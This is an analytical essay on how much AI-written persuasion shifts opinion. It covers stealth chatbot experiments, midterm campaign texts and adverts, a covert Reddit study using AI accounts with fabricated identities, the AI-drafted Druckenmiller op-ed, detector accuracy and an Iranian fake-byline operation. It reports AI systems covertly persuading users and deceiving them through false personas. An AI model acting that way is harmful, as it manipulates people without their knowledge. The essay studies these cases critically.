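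Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the one openly persuasive conversation. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations.

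The stealth effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.09 SD, or less if Kalla adjusted for people's earlier answers. Within that margin, the true effect could be as high as about 0.12 SD, a third of the open conversation's effect.

The gap may exist because the subject rarely came up. Kalla's abstract gives no figure for how often it did, but if a stealthy exchange were as persuasive as the open conversation, an average effect of 0.034 SD would mean that about 9 per cent of users had one (0.034 ÷ 0.36). That share is believable because most people have no reason to discuss a single economic policy with a chatbot.

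Another possibility is that the subject came up often but hidden persuasion is weak. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, suggests that hiding the aim makes little difference in itself. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change its effect, and their belief in the conspiracy still fell by 9.1 points. Shortening the AI's replies from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 also made no detectable difference. The only version whose effect differed clearly from that of the standard conversation was one in which the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

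A stealthy chatbot should therefore do about as well as an open one if it can present the same evidence, but often it can't. Someone who asks for help with a household budget will notice if the reply contains 500 words on tariffs, so a stealthy chatbot is limited to a sentence or two.

Timing probably also widened the gap. The open conversation came at the end, whereas the effect of a stealthy remark in the second week had more than a month to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again 5 to 10 months after their debating experiments, most of the AI's effect had disappeared.

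The most likely main cause is that users saw little argument, either because they seldom raised the policy or because the chatbot could add so little when they did. Researchers could test this with the chatbots' logs. Some people in the ordinary-chatbot group must also have raised the policy, and the two chatbots should have behaved the same way until then. Comparing only the people in each group who raised it would show how persuasive the stealthy replies were to those who saw them.

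A tiny effect can matter if the audience is large enough. Suppose a fifth of a country's adults use one company's chatbot, and it shifts their opinions by the 1 percentage point found in Kalla's experiment. National opinion would shift by 0.2 points, five times the immediate effect calculated earlier for an op-ed with half a million readers. But the company would run a serious risk of exposure for a small gain on one policy, and the 1-point effect may not be real.

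### The case that attention is the bottleneck

Simon made the general argument in September 2026, before Kalla's results came out. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) contrasts the AI in an experiment, whose participants have already agreed to listen, with a canvasser on a doorstep, who has to start talking before the door closes.

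Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion using a broader definition of persuasion. It includes winning attention, building relationships and deceiving people, as well as making a good argument. By this definition, Linch places current AI systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional, counting people who write books for a living among the professionals. Although *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found AI ahead of the experts, Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world.

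In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most studies of AI persuasion also don't measure whether people consider AI outreach legitimate. Someone who resents being contacted by a chatbot may stop reading almost immediately.

Tadepalli gives other reasons why studies are "easy-mode persuasion". He thinks that people who volunteer probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but this is doubtful because many people take surveys for the money, whatever the subject. His argument that participants trust the AI by default is better supported. DiGiuseppe and Robison reduced a chatbot's effect by 28 per cent by warning people that it was biased against their party, and real political opponents would give such warnings anyway. His remaining point, that the AI gets to write long, coherent paragraphs, applies to social media but not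 to newspapers, where any op-ed writer can do the same.

### Texts and adverts in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli takes real-world evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026, when some campaigns sent voters text messages from AI chatbots. These exchanges were the closest thing in the campaigns to the conversations in the experiments. He reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied kept chatting for an hour or more.

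CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports both figures, but they come from different people. The 1.7 per cent is from Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot. The figure for people who stayed an hour is from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that trains such chatbots for Democratic campaigns and so has an interest in making them look good. Vector had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 per cent.

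Staying for an hour is also a much stricter test than the one used in the experiments. In the American part of Lin and colleagues' study, conversations that changed people's views of presidential candidates typically lasted six minutes. The low reply rate is the more serious problem for campaigns. If Parsi's 400 conversations had matched the 21-point effect of the open conversation in Kalla's experiment, they would have won over 84 people, or one for every 274 texts. Even that estimate is generous, because voters' views of candidates usually move less than their views of policies, and some of the people who replied probably supported Parsi already.

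Nobody measured whether the texts changed any votes. It is also unclear whether 1.7 per cent is a poor result for AI, because CBS News gives no reply rate for similar texts from human volunteers. If volunteers usually get 1 per cent, the chatbot is better than people at getting attention. Parsi's campaign also planned to follow up the conversations with human phone calls. The chatbot was useful partly because it identified voters it rated as strongly opposed to Parsi, whom he then rang himself.

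Campaigns spent far more on adverts. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that spending on AI-generated adverts was at least $187 million, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90 per cent supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the adverts were often too absurd to work. One showed Michigan's Democratic Senate candidate hiding in a Trojan horse with Bernie Sanders. A programmer in Dallas remembered the AI adverts he saw as obviously fake, but couldn't remember what was in them.

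These adverts are a poor test of whether AI argues well. The experiments measured how well a language model persuades people with facts, but in the adverts AI supplied the pictures. The advert showing a Trojan horse full of socialists would have made the same argument if a film crew had produced it, and the same pictures might have been more effective with a better argument. Still, the campaign suggests that access to AI and a $187 million budget are not enough to make an advert memorable.

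### Why election results settle so little

Tadepalli's most ambitious argument draws on the election results. He reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, voters should have swung late towards the side that sent most of the messages, and the polls would have partly missed it. Republicans did most of the spending, but by his account the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

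We can't tell from a polling error alone whether AI adverts helped or hurt Republicans, because polls can be wrong for many other reasons. Democrats may be less willing to answer pollsters, for example, or more likely to vote than expected. Suppose those problems alone would have made the polls underestimate Democrats by five points, and the adverts won Republicans one point at the last moment. The final error would be four points. It would also be four points if the other problems had made the polls underestimate Democrats by three points and the adverts had lost Republicans one.

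Polls also miss only the changes in voters' opinions that happen after they are taken. If an AI advert won someone over in September, an October poll would already count that person as a Republican voter, so the advert would not affect the polling error. Even a losing party may have gained votes from its adverts, because it might have lost by more without them.

The Texas Republican Ken Paxton's Senate campaign shows how little can be learnt from individual races about whether AI adverts work. In the primary, an advert supporting him used AI to show his opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won. His campaign and its supporters then made several deepfake adverts about his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, but Paxton lost the general election. Someone who looked at only one of these races could conclude that AI adverts work or that they don't, depending on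 the race.

The midterms are evidence against very large effects. The polls overestimated Republicans by four points, so if there had been a ten-point late swing to Republicans, the polls would otherwise have been wrong by 14 points. An effect of about one point could have gone unnoticed, though it could decide a close race. To detect it, a campaign would have to send AI messages to randomly chosen precincts and compare their votes with those of other precincts.

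Tadepalli also cites foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that producing text isn't enough to attract an audience, but weaker evidence about the best operations, since OpenAI can report only on those it catches.

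### What it costs to persuade a voter

In their framework paper, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 by the usual campaign methods. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments behind the estimate. In the first, 5,150 people watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for a pro-immigration policy, or talked to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude posed as a human in some conversations and identified itself as an AI in others. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. A second experiment on three other issues found no consistent difference, or perhaps a slight advantage for the human.

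The lower cost of AI therefore didn't come from better arguments. Simon notes that the figures already include the cost of reaching people, and a rough calculation suggests that this is nearly all of the cost. Suppose that one conversation in 20 changes someone's mind and that running the AI costs 10 cents per conversation. Persuading one voter then takes $2 of computing, or 3 to 4 per cent of the $48 to $75 total. The rest pays for finding people and getting them to talk. Both numbers are assumptions, but computing would have to cost many times more to make up a large share of the total.

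The calculation supports the attention argument, because on these figures free AI would save a campaign only $2 per voter. But it also exposes a weakness in the argument. An AI twice as persuasive would halve the entire cost, because the campaign would need to reach only ten people to persuade one. A more persuasive AI is therefore worth more to a campaign when attention is expensive.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign advert on opinions about college fees for illegal immigrants. If newer chatbots persuade one and a half times as many people per conversation as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and nothing else has changed, the cost falls to between $32 and $50.

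Even if persuading each voter costs little, a campaign is limited by how many people reply. Persuading 1 per cent of America's 250 million adults at $48 to $75 each would cost $120 million to $188 million, no more than campaigns spent on AI adverts in 2026. But if one conversation in 20 succeeds, it would take 50 million conversations. If 1.7 per cent of people reply, as in West Virginia, the campaign would have to send 2.9 billion texts, or nearly 12 to every adult in the country, and people would have blocked the number long before then. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the usual methods are easier to expand.

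Op-eds look much cheaper, at somewhere between a few cents and a few dollars per mind changed, because writers pay little or nothing to reach an audience that the newspaper spent decades building. But they can't pay to make that audience larger.

### A covert test among people who wanted an argument

The best evidence that AI writing can change opinions comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where attention was not a problem because users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted comments there from AI-run accounts. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the AI comments were better than human ones at changing minds, and Linch puts them at the 98th percentile of real users.

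This experiment is closer to the experience of reading an op-ed than most of the evidence on AI persuasion. The comments were written arguments, and people read them in the course of their ordinary lives, with no researcher to please.

The percentile ranks the AI against other users, though, and doesn't measure how often it succeeded. If most commenters hardly ever change anyone's mind, an AI could beat 98 per cent of them and still fail most of the time. The people who reply on the forum are also mainly amateurs, and the posters had announced that they were willing to reconsider, which few newspaper readers do.

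The researchers had not asked the forum's users for consent, and the accounts used false identities. One was presented as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users who replied may have shared their own experiences with someone they believed had suffered something similar. The researchers stopped the study after a public backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses the comments using an archive that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

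Besides wronging the users, the lies make the result harder to interpret. It is hard to dispute someone who says they have lived through something, and a human who invented the same history might have been just as persuasive. The AI messages in Bai and colleagues' experiments contained almost no personal stories, whereas the Reddit accounts posted fabricated ones.

Linch agrees that the study was unethical, but thinks this makes it more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That is a fair point about propaganda, but it applies less to a politician or think tank that publishes an AI-written column under a real name, because reporters can check a real person's claims about their own life.

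### Whether AI could learn to win attention

Linch also suspects that most experiments understate what the models can do. Researchers publish months after testing, when better models are already out, and ethical rules stop them from using methods that a propagandist would use. As evidence, Linch compares the Reddit test with one by OpenAI, in which contractors rated written arguments like those people post on r/ChangeMyView. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test but the 98th in the live Reddit test.

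Some of that difference may well come from untapped ability. But the two tests measured different things. A contractor can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it, and the live accounts could claim to be trauma counsellors. The comparison shows that the setting matters a great deal, but not how much better a model would do in a newspaper.

AI could also learn to attract readers, which is a more direct reply to the attention argument. This should be easier to train than persuasion, because publishers can see within minutes which of two headlines got more clicks. A publisher could have a model write 20 headlines for every column, test them all and use the results to train the model.

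The gains would have to be very large to affect public opinion. If better headlines raised an op-ed's audience by 30 per cent, from 500,000 to 650,000, its immediate effect on national opinion would rise from 0.04 to 0.052 percentage points. Rivals can also use the same tools, and readers have limited time, so if every publisher improves its headlines, most of the gains cancel out. The first to do it well might have an advantage for a while.

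Chatbots can also reach people another way, because people come to them with questions. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for people to mention one economic policy, but a biased chatbot would have many more openings in the week before an election.

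So far there is little sign of a company using them. For the CITP post, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask about the midterms from their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. That lean is more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them.

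Outsiders are trying to influence the answers as well. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transport board in the Denver area who found that chatbots didn't recognise his race as real. He got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so the chatbots would have something to draw on. For the same reason, consultants now tell candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia and Reddit.

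An op-ed might work the same way. A column that only 5,000 people read could influence an answer that a chatbot gives to millions, without its author having to win their attention. But the Denver candidate supplied basic facts that nobody else had published. On a disputed question such as immigration, one column would compete with thousands of others, and a chatbot that summarised both sides would preserve little of its persuasive effect.

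### Readers who choose, and often agree already

Kalla's stealth result doesn't apply directly to books and op-eds. A column headlined "Abolish the corporate tax" is open persuasion, so its effect on people who read it through is better compared with that of his open conversation. Unlike that conversation, the column loses most of its potential audience before the first sentence, when people decide what to read.

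That decision also affects who is left to persuade. The Cato op-eds raised agreement by 20 points in a group where half already agreed with the author, which amounts to winning over 40 per cent of the rest. The next table keeps that rate and an audience of 500,000, but varies the share of readers who already agreed.

| Readers who already agree | Readers left to persuade | Won over by an ordinary column | Won over by a perfect column |
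|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 70% | 150,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| 90% | 50,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

A perfect column with an audience that is 90 per cent friendly persuades half as many people as an ordinary column with an evenly divided audience. An author who wants converts could gain more by moving to a publication with more opponents among its readers than from any improvement in the writing.

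The evidence on how AI messages affect readers who already agree is mixed. Bai and colleagues' AI messages had more effect on people who already supported the policy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Lin and colleagues' participants became firmer supporters of their candidate after talking to a chatbot on the same side. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, reports the opposite result. In that study, GPT-4 tried to make people either more or less sure of views on political issues, which is a different task from praising a candidate they already like.

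Opponents who choose to read a column may be unusually open to it, like the people who post on r/ChangeMyView. AI authorship might attract a few more of these readers. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that in one of four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, people were more willing to share opposing arguments, and to look for more information about them, when they thought the arguments came from AI. An author who hides the AI's role would lose that benefit.

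If Simon and Tadepalli are right, replacing a newspaper's columnists with an AI should change public opinion very little, even if the AI argues better, because the same people will read the page. AI would help most where an audience already exists and good writers are scarce, such as at a small trade magazine. If their critics are right, AI-written columns should start to draw more readers than human ones in the same newspaper when the bylines are equally well known. A newspaper could check this in a few weeks from its own page views, without surveying readers about politics.

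## An AI-written op-ed in The Wall Street Journal

On 24 August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak", an op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. It criticised the US Treasury for doubling its purchases of its own long-term bonds to at least $4 billion at a time. These buybacks tend to raise the bonds' price, which lowers their yield, the interest rate investors earn on them. According to The Western Journal's *Turns Out AI Wrote Billionaire's Widely-Cited Anti-Scott Bessent Op-Ed*, Druckenmiller argued that the Treasury was trying to manage prices, and that governments fail when they defend prices against economic fundamentals. The Treasury said the buybacks make bonds easier to trade and help it manage its debt.

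Readers soon noticed phrases typical of chatbots, such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management." The economist Claudia Sahm posted a result from Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram rated the whole column as AI-written. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller readily confirmed using AI and compared it to doing sums with a calculator. He denied that it had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

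### The name and the prose

The column attacked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who used to work with Druckenmiller under the investor George Soros. In 1992, according to Fortune (2026), Druckenmiller ran Soros's bet of roughly $10 billion against the pound, with a young Bessent on the team, and the fund made about $1 billion in a day. An attack on Bessent by a man often described as his mentor was news regardless of who wrote it, and NOTUS attributes the extra attention to their history. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, found the prose wooden but thought the column worked as a blunt rebuke. The column circulated widely in Washington and on Wall Street before anyone had confirmed that AI was used.

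The prose may still have helped. In an interview relayed by Choi Won-jin of the South Korean news agency Newspim, Druckenmiller joked that he was embarrassed only by how many people had told him the column was much better written than his usual work. But the Journal probably wouldn't have published the same text from an unknown investor. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion section, said he considers whether a contributor has the "standing and credibility" to make an argument, which a language model can't provide.

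Nobody measured whether the column changed its readers' opinions. Bond prices can't show whether it did, because too many other things move them. An experimenter could have separated the effect of Druckenmiller's name from the effect of the prose by randomly giving readers either the AI text or a draft he wrote himself, each with or without his name.

The debate over the column's authorship soon competed for attention with the debate about bonds. The Dossier's *The Wall Street Slop Journal* exaggerated in claiming that nobody was talking about the dispute with Bessent any more. Peck (2026), in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, reported that the column got more attention for its substance than for its style in the financial world, Druckenmiller's intended audience. Journalists and media critics seem to have paid more attention to authorship than to the buybacks.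 The controversy may have brought the column more readers, but many of them were probably looking for signs of a chatbot.

### Whether the opinion was his own

Gigot neither apologised nor added a note to the column. In a follow-up column, summarised by the Greek newspaper To Vima, he forbade his staff to draft with AI but held outside contributors to a different standard. He argued that politicians and executives already rely on speechwriters, and that what matters is whether the argument belongs to the person who signs it. He also doubted that disclosure would work, because editors would have to question every contributor about their chatbot use. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the Journal's reporters and their union worried about the precedent.

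The best argument for Gigot's position is that many op-eds are already ghost-written. Kennedy's *AI commentaries are an abomination*, which does not defend AI writing, points out that the voice in an op-ed often isn't that of its supposed author. The best argument against his position comes from an earlier newsletter by the Journal's own opinion section. *A.I. Is for Hacks* says its writer often has no opinion on a subject until trying to write about it. If drafting is part of working out what you think, someone who skips it may sign a view that they would have qualified or dropped while writing.

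That objection is weak in Druckenmiller's case, because he said he had been talking about this subject for more than 15 years. It is stronger for an official who needs a column within days on a topic they have barely considered.

### How much AI text opinion pages carry

The largest count comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which used Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human. The combined share was 9.3 per cent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones.

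At three leading newspapers, AI text was concentrated in the opinion pages.

| | Opinion pieces with AI text | News articles with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| *The New York Times* | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

Opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text, though at the *Times* the ratio was only 1.6. Of the flagged opinion pieces, 86.5 per cent were a mix of human and AI writing. The researchers also checked 100 flagged articles from different newspapers, most of them small, and only five disclosed the use of AI.

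A year later, Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, checked a month of guest essays in the same three papers. Of 310 essays, Pangram labelled 10 as AI, meaning it judged at least 80 per cent of the text to be AI-written, and another 40 as partly AI, for a total of 16 per cent. This can't be compared directly with the 2025 figure of 4.56 per cent, which also covers staff columnists, who hardly used AI. Albergotti was surprised that the number wasn't higher, and attributed this mainly to the quality of AI writing and partly to fear of embarrassment.

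Local politicians seem to use AI more. New York Focus' *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026) reports on 54 op-eds by elected officials that three New York outlets had published since 1 May. Pangram found AI text in 28 of them, none of which disclosed it. Nine politicians acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, in a total of ten articles. Five weren't sure, four denied it and nine did not respond.

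The uses they described varied. The team of Adrienne Adams, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, used AI to compile and summarise her past statements on child care. Frank Morano, a Republican on the New York City Council, used ChatGPT to organise his ideas about legalising cats in corner shops. Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the state Senate's technology committee and campaigns for AI regulation, signed an op-ed in which Pangram flagged a single paragraph. Her office said that it had not used AI but that one of several outside contributors had.

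### How far to trust an AI detector

All three counts relied on Pangram, so a systematic fault in it would distort them all. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who developed the detector, also co-wrote the newspaper study. The study reports that Pangram's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, is 0.001 per cent for news, or one in 100,000. A company spokesperson told Albergotti the rate was 0.01 per cent.

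The exact rate affects the totals less than one might expect. The table shows how many false alarms to expect at different rates if every text were human-written.

| False positive rate | False alarms in 310 guest essays | False alarms in 186,507 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 187 |
| 1% | 3 | 1,865 |
| Number actually flagged | 50 | 17,059 |

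Even if Pangram mistakenly flagged one in every 100 human-written texts, those mistakes would account for only about a tenth of the flags in either count.

Old articles can be used to check Pangram's accuracy without relying on the company's own figures. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so almost any flagged op-ed published before then is a false alarm. Pangram flagged about 0.1 per cent of the opinion pieces from the last months of 2022. That suggests a false positive rate of no more than about one in 1,000, although the estimate rests on very few articles. The rate may also have risen since then if writers who read a lot of AI text have started to sound like it.

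The researchers compared Pangram with another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed with 98.4 per cent of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4 per cent of its AI labels. Applying those rates to the full sample gives a rough idea of what GPTZero would have found:

9.1% × 0.784 + 90.9% × 0.016 ≈ 8.6%

So the two detectors would give nearly the same total while disagreeing about many individual articles. A newspaper can rely on a detector to estimate how much AI text it prints, but should be much more careful about using one to accuse a writer. If an editor checks 10,000 human-written submissions with a detector that is wrong once in 1,000, it will wrongly flag about ten of them as AI-written.

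Pangram rated a *Washington Post* essay by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as entirely AI-written. Schnell told Albergotti that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Schnell, who is from Venezuela, also noted evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. Albergotti mentions Stanford research that also suggests this.

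Even when a detector correctly flags a text as AI-written, it also doesn't show how the person used the AI. Someone who supplied every argument, debated with the model for hours and accepted its final wording could get the same score as someone who typed one prompt and submitted the result. The Dossier took Druckenmiller's 100 per cent score as proof that he had typed one prompt and submitted the result.

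Editors without a detector have little evidence for judging whether AI wrote a piece. Akum Norder, the opinion editor of the Albany *Times Union*, did not suspect AI in an op-ed by the city's mayor, Dorcey Applyrs, whose office later acknowledged using it. The first draft contained punctuation errors, and the style resembled four earlier pieces by the mayor.

### Newspaper rules

After the Druckenmiller column, Joshua Benton of the journalism site Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers about AI-written op-eds. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that none of those who replied would follow the Journal's example. Their rules still differ, as do those of other papers that had to explain themselves that month.

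| Newspaper | Rule for outside contributors |
|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | AI allowed if the argument is the author's own |
| *Los Angeles Times* | AI allowed for research, but no generated text |
| *Times Union* (Albany) | AI allowed for editing and proofreading, but not for writing |
| *USA Today* | AI allowed only for basic spelling and grammar checks |
| *The New York Times* | No AI in developing or drafting guest essays |
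| *The Washington Post* | Authors must confirm that AI did not create or alter the text |
| *Financial Times* | No AI in the writing process |

Strict rules have not kept AI text out of opinion pages. In Albergotti's count, Pangram flagged 12 guest essays in the *Times*, 17 in the *Post*, and the remaining 21 in the *Journal*. Megan Schrader of *The Denver Post* screens submissions with a detector but is certain that her paper has unknowingly published AI-written pieces.

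The rules can also treat similar cases very differently. Earlier in August, the *Financial Times* added a note to a column on tariffs by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to shorten his draft. The office of Assemblymember Landon Dais also used AI to shorten a piece after the New York *Daily News* asked it to cut more than 800 words. Helen Jung of *The Oregonian* told Nieman Lab that newspapers already print op-eds written by executives' communications staff, so it is hard to forbid ordinary people from using AI to polish their own writing. She would still reject a piece if AI had produced the argument or the draft.

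Accuracy is another reason for editors to care. The published version of the newspaper study, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims.

### Labelling laws in Europe and New York

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so. Disclosure isn't required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the timetable in the Act, the rule has applied since 2 August 2026, three weeks before Druckenmiller's column appeared.

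Most op-eds in edited newspapers should qualify for the exception, so a European paper could probably have printed the column without a label. The rule matters more for websites that publish AI text nobody has checked. But an anonymous site can falsely claim to have an editor, and regulators may struggle to find out who runs it.

The FAIR News Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2026, could also apply to op-eds edited with AI. It would require news outlets to label anything "substantially composed" by generative AI, with penalties starting at $1,000. Supporters and critics both expect it to cover outside contributors. When New York Focus published its findings in August, Governor Kathy Hochul had not said whether she would sign it. The state's newspaper publishers object that "substantially" is too vague. Dais's op-ed shows the difficulty, since his office could have supplied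 every idea in it even if a model rewrote many of the sentences.

### What people think of AI in political outreach

Labels might affect what people think of the person making an argument more than whether they accept the argument. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to judge a campaign that wanted to contact them about an issue they considered highly important. The researchers randomly described the campaign as wanting either to inform or to persuade, and as using either a human or an AI chatbot to do the talking.

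In both countries, people rated the chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid future contact with campaigns. People likewise rated outreach meant to persuade worse than outreach meant to inform. Willingness to take part was the only outcome that AI did not consistently affect, so people may disapprove of a chatbot and still talk to it.

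The participants were judging a description of a chatbot, not reading an op-ed, and newspaper readers usually don't know that AI was involved. The likely danger for a politician is that readers find out later. A citation in Andrew Cuomo's housing plan caused an uproar when it revealed that his campaign for mayor of New York had used ChatGPT for research, although his aides insisted that AI had not written the plan. Camille Rivera, a Democratic strategist, told New York Focus that she had recently refused a client's suggestion to write a campaign piece with AI.

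This fits the experiments in which AI labels barely reduced persuasion. A reader can accept the case for a child-care policy and still trust the candidate less for not having written it. Druckenmiller had less to lose because he wasn't running for office.

### Many columns from a few models

One language model can draft columns for thousands of people who have never met, far more than the handful of clients a ghost-writer has. If its drafts tend to use the same arguments or soften the same conclusions, they could change the range of opinion in newspapers without anyone intending it.

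Narrowing the range of opinion and tilting it towards one side are different problems. Suppose half of a newspaper's guest essays score 20 on a scale of support for a policy and half score 80. A model that moves every draft 10 points towards the middle would shrink the gap between the sides from 60 points to 40 but leave the average at 50. If it instead moved every draft 5 points in favour of the policy, the average would rise to 55 and the gap wouldn't change. At present either effect would be much smaller. If the model drafted only one essay in six, about the share in which Albergotti found any AI text, the average gap would shrink to about 57 points, or the average score would rise to just under 51.

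There is little direct evidence that this is happening on opinion pages. Links to the articles collected for the newspaper study are public, so other researchers could count the different arguments in flagged and unflagged guest essays on the same side of an issue. Finding fewer in the flagged essays would be suggestive but not conclusive, because the people who use AI may have had more conventional views to begin with.

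Editors can limit the damage by choosing pieces with conflicting views. AI may even widen the range of contributors. Julie Won, a New York City councilmember who speaks English as a second language, said AI tools helped her team refine an op-ed about her campaign for Congress, and Dais's chief of staff said the tools helped a small office handle a lot of work.

Much depends on how closely people check what they sign. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' experiment seldom edited what the AI wrote for them. Druckenmiller would surely have noticed a draft that praised the buybacks. Someone with no settled view is less likely to notice that a model has left out the best argument for the other side, or an unusual argument for their own.

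## Fake columnists in an influence campaign run from Iran

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT users in Iran who had invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in real publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the campaign "Bogus Bylines".

Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran, with headlines such as "Why Trump Blinked on Iran". The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, and they became more frequent after the war began in February 2026. One newspaper columnist writing twice a week would have produced about 130 pieces in those 15 months, so the campaign didn't need AI for speed.

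ChatGPT seems to have helped mainly with the English and with approaching editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators, who mostly gave their instructions in Persian, used it to improve long articles and prepare pitches. According to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, OpenAI's models did not generate all of the published material, so it is unclear how much of any one article an AI wrote. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, argues in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

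Press accounts differ on how many outlets published the articles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying "roughly a dozen online outlets". A *Washington Post* story, which Infobae published in Spanish, cites the company for a figure of at least 20. The story doesn't explain the difference, and the direct quotation is the safer source.

VOA and OpenAI disagree about who was responsible for the campaign. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* blames agents of the Iranian government. OpenAI said it couldn't identify the actor, but that the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running an influence campaign for hire. The government could have been the firm's client, but OpenAI did not establish that.

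### How one column reached a Florida weekly

One of the invented journalists, Ervin Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer. In September 2026 the *Port St. Joe Star*, a small weekly newspaper in Florida, printed a column under his name warning that Americans would be paying for the war long after the fighting ended. According to Infobae, the column came from PeaceVoice, a small progressive think tank in Oregon that distributes opinion pieces to newspapers and had been sending them to the *Star* for years.

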